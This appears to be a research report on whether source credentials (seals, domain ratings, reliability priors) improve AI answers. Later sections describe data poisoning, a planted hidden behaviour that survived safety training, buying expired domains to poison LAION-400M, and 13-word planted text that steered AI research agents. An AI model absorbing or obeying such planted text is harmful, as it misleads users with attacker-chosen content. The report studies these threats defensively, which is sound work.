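The labelled model matched the average score of a standard model trained on 50% more text. Labels also helped models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and models trained on two other web collections. The final stage of training without labels was essential. Skipping it lowered the average to 50.3, because the model had been trained on text labelled with an address and the tests included none.

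Of the results in these experiments, the TruthfulQA scores come closest to measuring factual accuracy. They rose with labels, but almost as much with more text of the same kind, so it is hard to attribute the gain to knowledge of the source. The researchers also trained only one model for each condition, and small differences between single runs can be due to chance.

In a further test, the researchers replaced every domain name with a random string, and the average was still 56.7. This makes it less likely that the model relied on what it knew about publishers. The labels seem to have worked by showing which documents belonged together. The model may then have learned which groups were most useful, or it may have organised the text better without judging any group's quality.

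After training, users can also put an address before a question, and then its meaning does matter. On a test of common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also helped. The model could not have learned anything from a site that didn't exist, so it was responding partly to what the address sounded like.

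A certificate would be a much coarser label than an address, because it would put thousands of unrelated sites into one group. Coarser labels did worse in these experiments. Using only the last part of the address, such as "org", lost much of the benefit. Labelling only the most common 2% of addresses, which covered 65% of the documents, worked less well than labelling all of them. Over 90% of health sites never had a HONcode seal, so a HONcode label would have left them in a single unlabelled group. A certificate records an outside judgment that an address lacks, but nobody seems to have tested whether a model can use it.

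Later work has also found limits to address labels. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), domain names helped less than full addresses, perhaps because the rest of an address often names the page's topic. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports that test results improved only when the model received a longer prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers a possible reason. It tested models trained on artificial languages with known rules, and those that had relied on labels during training were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage. Labels could therefore help least with short questions, though chatbot developers usually place longer instructions before a user's question.

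Allen-Zhu and Li had tested the basic idea in 2024 under more controlled conditions. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes how they trained models on artificial biographies mixed with unrelated text, then tested the models' recall of the biographical facts. Adding a special token before each biography improved recall. Mohri and colleagues add that junk text significantly reduced how much knowledge the models in that study could store.

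Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped the model recognise a high-quality source, much as a web address might. But their experiment had only two sources, and the useful one had its own label. It also measured how much the model remembered, not whether the model chose the true statement when sources disagreed. The earlier experiment with two named news sources tested that choice more directly, but it was small.

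### Reputable sites that block AI crawlers

Filters and labels can work only with the text that crawlers collect, and publishers are increasingly withholding theirs. A website can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rater, to compare the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. They also sent requests under the names of two AI crawlers to see which sites refused them.

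| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, September 2023 | 23% | 4.6% |
| Asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, May 2025 | nearly 60% | 9.2% |
| Asked Common Crawl to stay away, May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Refused requests in the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The figures for Common Crawl matter most for open models. Suppose a crawl covers 900 reputable news sites and 100 misinformation sites. If Common Crawl obeyed every request at the May 2025 rates, it would keep about 97 misinformation sites but only 465 reputable ones, and the share of misinformation sites would rise from 10% to 17%. Being open to Common Crawl would then be like a seal that misinformation sites are almost twice as likely as reputable ones to hold, and the developer would start with a worse pool before filtering anything.

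This calculation probably overstates the effect on current training data. It counts sites rather than pages, and developers also use years of older crawls. The collection behind *CuraWeb*, for example, goes back to 2013, long before most publishers objected to AI crawlers. The effect should be strongest for recent events, which older crawls can't cover. Developers can also license articles from publishers.

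Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether crawlers obeyed the files or which sites ended up in any model's training data. Their results on outright refusal are also less one-sided. Reputable sites were more likely to refuse both tested crawlers (16.9% against 9.8%), but about a quarter of each group refused ClaudeBot.

Blocking limits what a credential can achieve. A developer who kept only highly rated news sites would remove the misinformation but still lack recent articles from about half of those sites. Ranking or labelling would not restore the missing articles. Highly rated sites could even be more likely to have missing text, since reputable publishers have more reason to protect articles they hope to sell.

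### Deliberately planted text

The averages above describe what happens when nobody is trying to influence a model. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) warns of data poisoning, in which someone publishes false claims on websites so that models absorb them during training. Even if most health pages were accurate, a model could still learn a false claim about a drug that few other pages discuss.

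Later training may not repair the damage from bad data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz cite research in which a hidden behaviour planted in a model survived the training meant to make it safe and helpful. Their own results suggest that quality classifiers are a weak defence, because false text in an encyclopaedic style can score well.

A source filter makes it harder to plant text in training data, because an attacker can no longer simply set up a new website. How well the filter protects the data depends on who can publish on the sites that pass it. Many reputable sites publish readers' comments, sponsored articles or contributions from outsiders, and a credential for the whole site covers those pages too.

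## Ranking and citing retrieved pages by source

Developers can also use source credentials at retrieval, where errors are easier to correct than in a filter on training data. If a certifier withdraws a credential, the system can apply the change to the next question, whereas a trained model keeps what it has learned. Researchers can also test this use easily by giving the system different pages for the same questions. Their results suggest that favouring reputable sources can make answers more accurate when a search returns both good and bad pages. But a strong preference can exclude correct pages, and an answer that cites a reputable source can still be wrong.

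### How a reliability prior changes the ranking

The method that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested first retrieves three times as many pages as it needs, based only on their similarity to the question. To select five pages, it retrieves 15, multiplies each one's similarity by the reliability prior of its source, and keeps the five with the highest scores. A page outside the first 15 can't be selected, however reliable its source.

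Suppose a health agency on an approved list has an old page recommending a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. A specialist's website that isn't on the list gives the current advice and matches a user's question more closely.

| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed but outdated | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Unlisted but correct | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The outdated page ranks well above the specialist's page, which would score only 0.50 even with a perfect similarity of 1. With these priors, an unlisted page needs more than twice the similarity of a listed page to outrank it, so no unlisted page can outrank a listed page whose similarity is above 0.5.

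Priors can have this effect even when they look moderate. Suppose the 15 candidates' similarities range from 0.6 to 0.9, so the highest is 1.5 times the lowest. Any source whose prior is less than two-thirds of another's will then always rank below it. With the priors in the test, a blog (0.50) could never outrank a government page (0.90), and similarity would mostly decide the order among sources of the same type.

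Raising the specialist's prior to 0.9 would put the correct page ahead, 0.81 to 0.80. But an unlisted page with false advice and the same similarity would also get 0.81. The formula can't separate the two because it doesn't account for accuracy. It doesn't account for age either, though a developer could add a penalty for old pages.

### A test on 120 health documents

In July 2026, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried the formula on 110 ordinary health documents and ten that contained deliberately false or misleading medical claims. They asked ten questions on subjects such as vaccine safety and drug interactions. Adding priors raised the average share of relevant pages in the top five from 48% to 72%.

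A page counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even if it was inaccurate. The priors did much less to remove false pages. With priors, the average number of false pages in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, and for two of the ten questions the number rose from one to two. Removing false pages therefore explains little of the gain in relevance. More likely, the relevant pages in this small collection tended to come from sources with high priors.

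The conditions were also favourable, because every false page was labelled as AI-generated or user-generated and so had a prior of 0.30 or 0.40. A real system would have to work out each page's source type, and a false page labelled as peer-reviewed would escape the penalty.

One possible reason so many false pages survived despite their low priors is that few reliable pages closely matched the questions, and reranking can't add pages the search didn't find. A user-generated page with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.32, enough to outrank a journal article with a similarity below 0.34.

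The researchers also varied the gap between the highest and lowest priors for four of the questions. A gap of 0.65 raised the share of relevant pages from 50% to 80%, but a gap of 0.25 raised it only to 55%. Four questions are too few to establish a general pattern, but if the result holds more widely, developers must choose between a small gap that does little and a large one that can shut out correct pages from unlisted sources.

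### A system with a minimum rating

When developers set priors by hand for each type of source, all blogs get the same prior. A developer can instead look up a rating for each domain. A team from universities in Germany, Poland and the United States did this for TREC 2025, a set of shared tests for search systems. The team entered the DRAGUN track, where each system had to write a short report, with citations, on whether to trust a news article and suggest questions that a reader should ask about it.

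*From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model wrote questions about an article, such as who owned its publisher, and expanded them into search terms. The software searched a large collection of web passages, and a ranking model reordered the first 1,000 results by relevance. A language model then selected the results that helped to answer each question. The software looked up each result's domain in a published set of ratings from 0 to 1, and its strictest setting kept the top three relevant documents from domains rated at least 0.7.

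Domains without a rating got 0, the same score as Natural News, a site at the bottom of the published scale. An unrated hospital or court would therefore fail, even though its website might be the best source on a disputed claim. This could happen often. When researchers compared the ratings with a list of the 5.5 million most popular websites, only 7,523 sites were on both, about 0.14% of the list. This low coverage matters when a system uses the ratings to judge every page it finds, though it isn't a flaw in the ratings themselves, which were meant for news sites.

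A different default would not solve this. Any single value puts all unrated sites on the same side of the cutoff, so the system either rejects the unrated hospital or admits a fraudulent site that nobody has rated yet.

The system's reports did poorly. Assessors had listed what a good report on each article should cover, and the official score for supporting those points averaged about 0.08 over 30 articles. The best report scored 0.31 and nine scored zero. Alwasiak and colleagues think the retrieved evidence often only partly addressed the articles' claims. The cutoff may have contributed by removing useful pages, but the team did not submit a version without it for comparison.

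They did find that reordering results by relevance raised the average trust rating of the domains, although the ranking model was not given the ratings. A better relevance model may therefore provide some of the benefit that a developer expects from a credential.

### Where the domain ratings come from

Lin, Lasser and colleagues combined six existing sets to produce the ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023).

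| Set | Domains rated |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 |
| Compilation by Lasser and colleagues | 4,767 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 |
| Iffy index of unreliable sources | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 |
| Eight professional fact-checkers | 60 |

The sets agreed fairly well about which outlets were better, with correlations between pairs of sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect more than a single organisation's opinion, though the sets were not fully independent. The sites in the Iffy index come from Media Bias/Fact Check's low ratings, and Lasser and colleagues compiled their set from other organisations' lists.

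Raters can agree on the order of outlets and still disagree about which ones clear a cutoff. These are four of the examples that Lin and colleagues give:

| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Fact-checkers | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Huffington Post | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

At a cutoff of 0.7, the first three outlets would pass under Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, the first two under the combined ratings, and none under the fact-checkers' ratings. A developer who picks a set of ratings and a cutoff therefore makes editorial decisions about particular outlets, perhaps without noticing.

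Most domains were missing from most of the sets, so Lin and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the missing ratings. They then calculated the single score that best captured what the sets had in common, which accounted for 68% of the variation. NewsGuard doesn't allow others to publish combined scores that use its ratings, so the public version leaves out those ratings. Given the sizes of the other sets, at least 1,800 of the 11,520 domains must have had ratings only from NewsGuard. The public scores for those domains are based largely on estimates, but software that applies a 0.7 cutoff treats an estimate like any other rating.

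Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining ratings can't remove a bias that all the raters share. They also point out that poor sites often reprint articles from good ones such as the Associated Press, and a cutoff would reject those copies too.

### Asking a model to judge the source

A developer could avoid ratings and ask a language model which sources to trust. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this by having five fairly small open models score lists of web domains for authority, then comparing the scores with PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a site. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank when it was given only the domain names. Adding text from the websites usually made its judgments of whole lists worse, perhaps because the text drew attention to style.

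PageRank measures prominence rather than accuracy, so this result alone doesn't show that models can recognise reliable sources. A second experiment, by Yao and colleagues, is more useful. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects prone to misinformation, such as whether drinking water with meals harms digestion. They collected ten web pages for each question through Bing, deliberately mixing prominent and obscure sources. A model scored the pages in one of three ways, then answered using the highest-scoring ones. One way was to score authority from the web addresses alone.

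| Model | All ten pages | Top three by relevance | Top three by usefulness | Top three by authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 52% | 58% | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 42% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 55% | 48% | 72% |

With all ten pages, the models did little better than guessing. Choosing pages by the authority of their source raised accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points in every model, while choosing by relevance lowered it in four of the five. This is the strongest evidence here for ranking by source, because the researchers measured whether answers were right, not just whether sources looked respectable.

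The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which obscure sites were likely to mislead and made sure the pages included some. A search engine that already favours prominent sites leaves less for a second filter to remove. The models were also small and answered without extended reasoning, so stronger ones might handle conflicting pages better. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that PageRank can underrate respected specialist blogs with few links and new sources that haven't had time to collect them.

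Models seem to be worse at matching expert judgments of credibility. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate 7,523 news sites from their domain names, then compared the results with Lin and colleagues' combined expert ratings. The average correlation was 0.79 between models, but only 0.50 between a model and the experts. Using ratings from several models would therefore add less than it seems, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

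This 0.50 isn't directly comparable with the 0.75 in *AuthorityBench*. The lists in that test were easier to put in order because each contained one domain from every level of PageRank, from the most obscure to the most prominent.

Some of the mistakes were simple confusions, as when five of the nine models took aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Larger models more often declined to rate sites they had too little information about, while smaller ones tended to guess. Only 41% of the sites were rated by all nine models. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, found the same pattern for the 20 most popular outlets in Bangladesh. Popular outlets outside the United States can evidently be as unfamiliar to a model as obscure American ones.

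Yang and Menczer also found that every model had a liberal bias in its default ratings of American sources. Telling a model that it identified as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings towards outlets on that side. A company that gives its chatbot a political personality could therefore unintentionally change which sources the chatbot rates as credible. A published list doesn't change with the wording of a prompt, and outsiders can check it for bias.

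The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better judges. But the older GPT-3.5 also had a correlation of 0.50 with the experts, so general progress in models had not improved agreement by then.

### False claims in official documents

If models give more weight to authoritative sources, an error in such a source could do more damage. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Mahmud Omar and colleagues gives some reason for concern. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes fooled the 20 models tested more often than mistakes in social media conversations did.

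According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, researchers tested models on real discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted into each, health misinformation from public forums and social media, and 300 invented cases that doctors had checked. They ran more than 3.4 million prompts, some of which used common logical fallacies to support the false claim. An appeal to authority made models more likely to accept the claim, while most other fallacies made them less likely to, as reported in *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*. Larger models tended to be harder to fool, with some exceptions.

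An official setting may make a false claim more persuasive to a model, and the result for appeals to authority supports this, but discharge notes also differ from social media posts in other ways. They use confident clinical language, and the notes in this study surrounded the false recommendation with genuine details about a patient. Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, emphasized how a claim is written. If he is right, anyone who can imitate a doctor's style can get the same effect without a credential. A cleaner test would put the same false sentence in the same document and change only the name of the source.

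The texts were also part of the prompt, rather than web pages that a system had found and ranked. Still, an approved list would tend to select pages with the formal medical style that seems to have misled the models, which could cancel part of the list's benefit. Suppose that 10 of every 100 retrieved pages contain a false claim and a model repeats 30% of these claims, making three errors. A list that halves the number of false pages should halve the errors to 1.5. But if the model repeats 45% of the false claims on official-looking pages, the errors fall only to 2.25, so the list achieves half the expected reduction.

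### Microsoft's preferred health sources

Microsoft's Copilot Health uses a list of preferred sources. Microsoft's *Health Check* says that Copilot's health answers are "anchored upon thousands of credible sources". Copilot also shows answer cards written by experts at Harvard Health. Microsoft's consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day, according to Gross and colleagues, so even a slight preference in the ranking could affect many people.

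Microsoft's own clinical team decides which organisations meet the National Academy of Medicine's principles, and the Academy does not certify the resulting list. The team may well choose good sources, but the launch announcement doesn't name the selected organisations, so a publisher can't tell from it whether it is on the list, and a researcher can't check the choices against the principles.

Microsoft says that favouring these organisations improved the quality and reliability of answers. In the announcement, it gives no figures for this and doesn't say how strongly the system favours a listed source. The worked example suggests the strength matters a great deal. A slight preference would mainly affect the order of pages that otherwise rank closely, whereas a strong one could put an outdated page from a listed organisation above a correct page from anyone else.

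Copilot Health is itself certified under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, which means that an independent body has checked how Microsoft builds, manages and improves the AI behind the service. Like the HONcode, this is largely a check on process, and it doesn't establish that a particular medical answer is correct.

### Reputable sources and correct answers

Whether a cited source is reputable, whether the page supports the answer, and whether the answer is right are separate questions. The question about drinking water with meals shows how they can come apart. In the example that Yao and colleagues give, the Mayo Clinic says that water causes no problem, while some lifestyle blogs claim that it hinders digestion. A chatbot could produce any of these combinations:

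| Chatbot's answer | Page it cites | Reputable source? | Page supports answer? | Answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water is harmless | Mayo Clinic page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water hinders digestion | Mayo Clinic page | Yes | No | No |
| Water is harmless | Blog that agrees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Water hinders digestion | Blog that agrees | No | Yes | No |

A source credential is direct evidence only of whether the source is reputable. Favouring credentialed sources would help to prevent mistakes that come from believing a blog, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from misreporting the Mayo Clinic. It would also penalise the blog that got the answer right. The outdated agency page in the earlier example is reputable but fully supports a wrong answer.

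Yang and Menczer cite an audit in which Liu and colleagues found that answers from AI search engines often contained unsupported claims. How much this matters depends on the system. Suppose that 90% of cited pages are accurate and that 80% of a chatbot's statements match the page they cite, whether or not the page is accurate. Then 72% of statements match an accurate page. Using better sources to raise page accuracy to 95% would increase this to 76%, while raising the match rate to 90% instead would increase it to 81%.

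Citing a well-known source can make misreporting worse, because readers may not open the link. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ding and colleagues showing that people trust an answer more when it has citations, even if they don't check them carefully. A false statement beside a link to a famous hospital could therefore mislead more readers than the same statement beside a link to an unknown blog.

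*SourceBench* audits the sources that AI systems cite. Jin and colleagues put 100 questions to twelve systems, including chatbots, AI search tools and ordinary Google search, and graded the 3,996 pages they returned. Each page got one to five points on each of eight criteria, including factual accuracy, freshness, clear ownership and the reputation of the domain. A language model did most of the grading, following examples from 45 pages that two graduate students had marked. Its scores were usually within about half a point of theirs, but the average error for freshness was 0.9 points.

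The pages that GPT-5 cited scored highest overall, at 89 out of 100. The other systems scored between 78 and 83, with Google search at 80. GPT-5 also had the smallest overlap with Google's results, so a user would not have found most of its good sources on Google's first pages. The questions were general ones about shopping, facts, debates and everyday life, so the ranking may not hold for health questions. One of the researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

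The figures for factual accuracy partly measure the same habits as a process check. To get full marks, a page had to support its claims with primary sources such as government or scientific publications, so a correct page with no references would score lower. The studies that compared HONcode certification with similar checklists had the same problem.

Jin and colleagues also compared sources with answers. They used questions that require several steps of reasoning and counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference answer, which helps explain the low scores. The source scores are averages over all 100 questions.

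| System | Reputation of cited domains (out of 5) | Overall source score (out of 100) | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.74 | 89.1 | 18% |
| Gensee | 4.10 | 81.8 | 14% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 4.33 | 83.4 | 10% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 4.18 | 78.5 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.08 | 81.3 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.99 | 79.4 | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.96 | 79.0 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.06 | 78.3 | 7% |
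| GPT-4o | 4.18 | 81.5 | 5% |

The table gives only weak support for their conclusion that the quality of sources strongly affects the quality of answers. Across the nine systems, the correlation between the reputation of cited domains and the share of right answers is about 0.7, but it drops to about 0.1 without GPT-5. GPT-5 could be better at both choosing sources and reasoning, without one causing the other. GPT-4o cited domains with about the same reputation as Perplexity's but gave half as many right answers. The controlled comparison in *AuthorityBench*, in which the same model answered the same questions from different pages, is much better evidence that sources matter.

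*SourceBench* also found almost no relationship between a page's freshness and any other criterion, including its domain's reputation. Freshness was the least accurately graded criterion, which could hide a weak relationship. But if the finding is right, the outdated page on an approved site is a realistic example, and a developer who favours reputable domains needs to check dates separately.

An audit with prepared questions can't show how often real users get bad health advice. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation to learn exactly what ChatGPT had told him. Outside researchers can't study users' conversations either, because AI companies don't give them access. A company could compare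 its answers with and without a preference for credentialed sources and publish the error rates, which would be more informative than a count of the credible organisations on its list.

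## How credentials are faked, bought and outdated

The fourth premise is that publishers game credentials once they matter. Gaming means getting the mark without the quality it is supposed to indicate, for instance by copying a seal or buying a website that has one. It differs from adverse selection, which concerns who applies. A certified site can also drift, or change after the certifier has checked it, perhaps with no intent to deceive. All of this has happened to health seals or search rankings, but few studies have measured how often.

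### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. In the worked example near the start of this report, 210 of 255 sealed pages were accurate, or 82%. Suppose AI systems start to cite only sealed pages, and one in five of the unsealed inaccurate pages gains a seal as a result. That adds 51 inaccurate pages, so 210 of 306 sealed pages are accurate, or 69%. A sealed page is then slightly less likely to be accurate than a page picked at random from the whole collection, where 70% are accurate.

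Honest publishers would respond to the same incentive. If one in five of the unsealed accurate pages also gained a seal, 76% of sealed pages would be accurate, so the seal would lose only half its value. The damage therefore depends on whether honest or dishonest publishers respond more strongly, and in the example based on Edelman's formula, the dishonest site had more to gain.

Working to meet a standard can also do some good. The eBay sellers who improved just enough to qualify for a badge still cancelled fewer orders, which is what buyers wanted. Adding a funding statement to get a health seal helps readers less.

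### Copied and expired seals

The simplest way to fake a credential is to copy its logo. Eysenbach illustrated his 2000 editorial with a screenshot of what he called a quackery site displaying the HONcode logo. In the exchange between Nater and colleagues, the foundation behind HONcode replied that the site had used the logo fraudulently and had removed it the year before at the foundation's demand.

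The Health On the Net Foundation needed sites to cooperate, because its strongest sanction was to cut the link between a seal and its certificate page. Eysenbach pointed out that some sites with the seal had never included the link, so the sanction did not affect them. According to a 2014 post on a blog in the foundation's name, the foundation could not force a webmaster to remove the seal. It is unclear who wrote the post. The foundation had more control when it hosted the seal's image itself, but not over a site that displayed its own copy.

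Someone therefore had to notice the misuse. According to Ball, the foundation monitored sites through complaints as well as automatic and manual surveillance. The 2014 post asked the public to report misuse to the foundation or to Quackwatch, a website that investigates dubious medical claims. But few visitors checked certificates. Ball reports that about 12,000 people a day opened one from a certified site, or about 1.5 for each of roughly 8,000 sites. Large health portals probably received most of those clicks.

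Nobody seems to know how common copied seals were. *Evidence-based Patient Choice and Consumer health informatics in the Internet age* noted in 2001 that it was unclear how many of the several thousand sites with the logo had put the principles into practice. The foundation later measured compliance, but only among sites it had certified, which left out any that had copied the seal without applying.

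Expired seals may have been a bigger problem. Two years after the foundation began charging for renewal, Ball reported that it had asked half of the previously certified sites to pay and 32% had done so. If this means 32% of the sites it asked, about two-thirds had not paid, though some may have paid later. Any unpaid site that kept the logo after its certificate ran out was displaying an expired seal. The figure also suggests that the scheme lost more members by charging than its growing total implies. When the foundation closed in 2022, every seal still on display became out of date.

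To avoid relying on copied or expired logos, AI developers can look up a domain in the certifier's own list instead of searching the page for a seal. A system that uses a language model to judge a page from its text is more vulnerable to false claims, since anyone can write that their page is certified.

### Changes between reviews

A site can stop complying with a certification scheme's principles while its certificate is still valid. In the French comparison that Boyer and colleagues reported, 11% of sites broke at least one principle six to eight months after certification. As a rough estimate, if every site complied at the start and sites kept falling out of compliance at the same rate, about 18% would be in breach by the annual review. On average, about 9% of certified sites would be in breach at any given time. The true rate could be lower, because assessors may have missed some breaches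 at the first review.

If no one complained, a HONcode lapse could last up to a year, or six months on average if lapses began at random times. The Journalism Trust Initiative's mid-term audit sets a similar limit. When TRUSTe skipped an annual recertification, the maximum rose to two years.

A website may pass review while still breaking the rules. A critic alleged on the medical blog Better Health that the foundation had repeatedly approved a dental association's website, possibly since a review in January 2004, even though almost every page broke the principles. This is one person's allegation, but it is plausible given how short the reviews were.

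### Rented reputation

A publisher can maintain its standards for its own articles while selling space to someone who doesn't share them. Search marketers call this "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation). An outside company places pages on an established website so that they rank higher than they would on the company's own site. Google's spam policies include the example of a medical site hosting a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos". The tactic can work because Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, and a source credential relies on the same presumption.

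Google (2024) announced a policy against "site reputation abuse" in March 2024, and it took effect that May. It covered only third-party pages that a site hosted without close oversight and that were meant to manipulate rankings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reported the effect in Germany the following January. A search for discount codes for the retailer Zalando had returned many news websites, but the third-party pages then vanished from the top results. This was only one search, but it suggests that renting out space was common among established news publishers.

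*Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, which earn a commission on sales, are ordinary sources of income for news organisations. A Google spam penalty could remove such a section from search results almost overnight. According to The Current, the German media company ActMeraki complained in April 2025, and other European publishers raised similar concerns. On 13 November the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*).

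Google gave way in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that, from 30 August, its penalties would no longer affect searches made there. Google may instead separate the rented section from the rest of the site, so that the section eventually ranks on its own. The penalties still apply elsewhere, so the same page can rank well in Germany but badly in the United States.

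A Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that he said had unfairly penalised publishers. In remarks quoted in The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), he said the Commission would monitor the new policy but did not say it had closed the inquiry. A breach could cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. The think tank ITIF presented the change as a cost of regulation in *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026).

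The practical difference between a penalty and separation may be smaller than the dispute suggests. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a penalty pushes a page below where it would otherwise rank, while separation only removes the help it was getting from its host. The reliability priors from the previous section can illustrate separation in an AI system. Suppose a government health site with a prior of 0.90 hosts an outside company's page, and the page has a similarity of 0.80 to a user's question. The page scores 0.72. If the system separates the page and gives it a blog's prior of 0.50, the score falls to 0.40. That seems fair, since the page may be accurate but hasn't earned the health site's credential.

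Someone still has to decide which pages to separate. Google's reviewers consider whether a page looks like the rest of the site and matches its quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils that a business publication had copied from an online marketplace, but not against a freelancer's cooking section that a news site had edited and labelled as its own. Google describes these human reviews as rare. A certifier would need much more than 80 minutes per site to judge every section this way.

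### Inherited reputation

When a publisher lets its domain name lapse, somebody else can buy it, along with some of the site's reputation. The Hairpin, an independent website run by women, stopped publishing in 2018, and its domain expired in 2023. According to Search Engine Journal, a Serbian DJ, Nebojsa Vujinovic, promptly bought it and filled it with AI-generated articles. He told Wired that he wanted the domain for its authority and reputation. Some of the original articles remained, but their authors' names were replaced with those of men who had no trace online. The site would therefore still have passed a simple check for named authors.

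By March 2024 Google had removed The Hairpin from its search results. That month it also introduced a policy against expired domain abuse. The policy's current examples include a former medical charity's site that now sells medical products. Such a site would stay on an approved list that nobody updates.

Long-lived lists probably contain many lapsed domains. Ball estimated that about 30% of websites disappear over ten years. At that rate, a list of 8,000 sites would lose about 2,400 in a decade, although some owners would keep paying for the domain after closing the site.

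Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that expired domains put training data at risk. Some large image collections consisted only of web addresses and captions, so each developer had to download the images again, sometimes years after the list's compilers had seen them. By then some of the domains had expired, and for about $60 someone could have bought enough of them to control about 40,000 of the 400 million images in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. The researchers recommended publishing a digital fingerprint of each file with the list, so that developers could detect any that had changed.

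This weakness matters less for text, because Common Crawl distributes stored copies of pages. Buying a domain today can't change a page that Common Crawl saved in 2015, though it can affect the next crawl. Retrieval has become more exposed since 2023, because chatbots now routinely search the live web. They retrieve whatever a domain's current owner publishes, and a credential awarded to the previous owner could raise that content's ranking.

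### Writing to be cited by AI systems

Some marketers now try to influence AI answers directly. Google's definition of spam includes attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search engine. Google added this in May 2026 to clarify that its existing rules covered AI answers (PPC Land, 2026). Google seems to take the practice seriously, but the clarification isn't evidence of how common or successful it is.

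In an experiment at Cornell Tech, 13 words of planted text could insert a recommendation into 38% to 51% of sessions with AI research agents, according to *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge*, a summary by the marketing agency Truelogic. The researchers found no reliable defence that didn't also make the results worse for users. These experimental rates don't show how often marketers succeed in practice.

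Rewriting a whole page can also help, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed for training data in their experiment with encyclopaedic style. Such editing isn't always harmful. A publisher who adds dates and references in the hope of being cited may make a page more useful, as long as the references support what it says.

Neither experiment tested a source credential, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how marketers respond when an AI system starts to favour credentialed sites. Marketers who couldn't get a new website cited would probably try to place text on a credentialed one instead. Thirteen words would fit in a reader's comment, and Google's site reputation policy exempts forums and comment sections because they exist for outsiders to write in.

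### Technical remedies

Several remedies could make credentials harder to game, but each leaves some routes open.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live status check | A reliable service that answers every query | Copied and expired seals | Drift, rented pages, sold domains |
| Random re-inspection | Assessors' time | Tidying up before a known review date | Brief lapses, sections nobody inspects |
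| Dated snapshots | Keeping and matching old records | Later changes that affect older text | Pages that were already false |
| Credential tied to the owner | Checking who owns each site | Reputation inherited with a domain | Rented pages, sale of the whole company |

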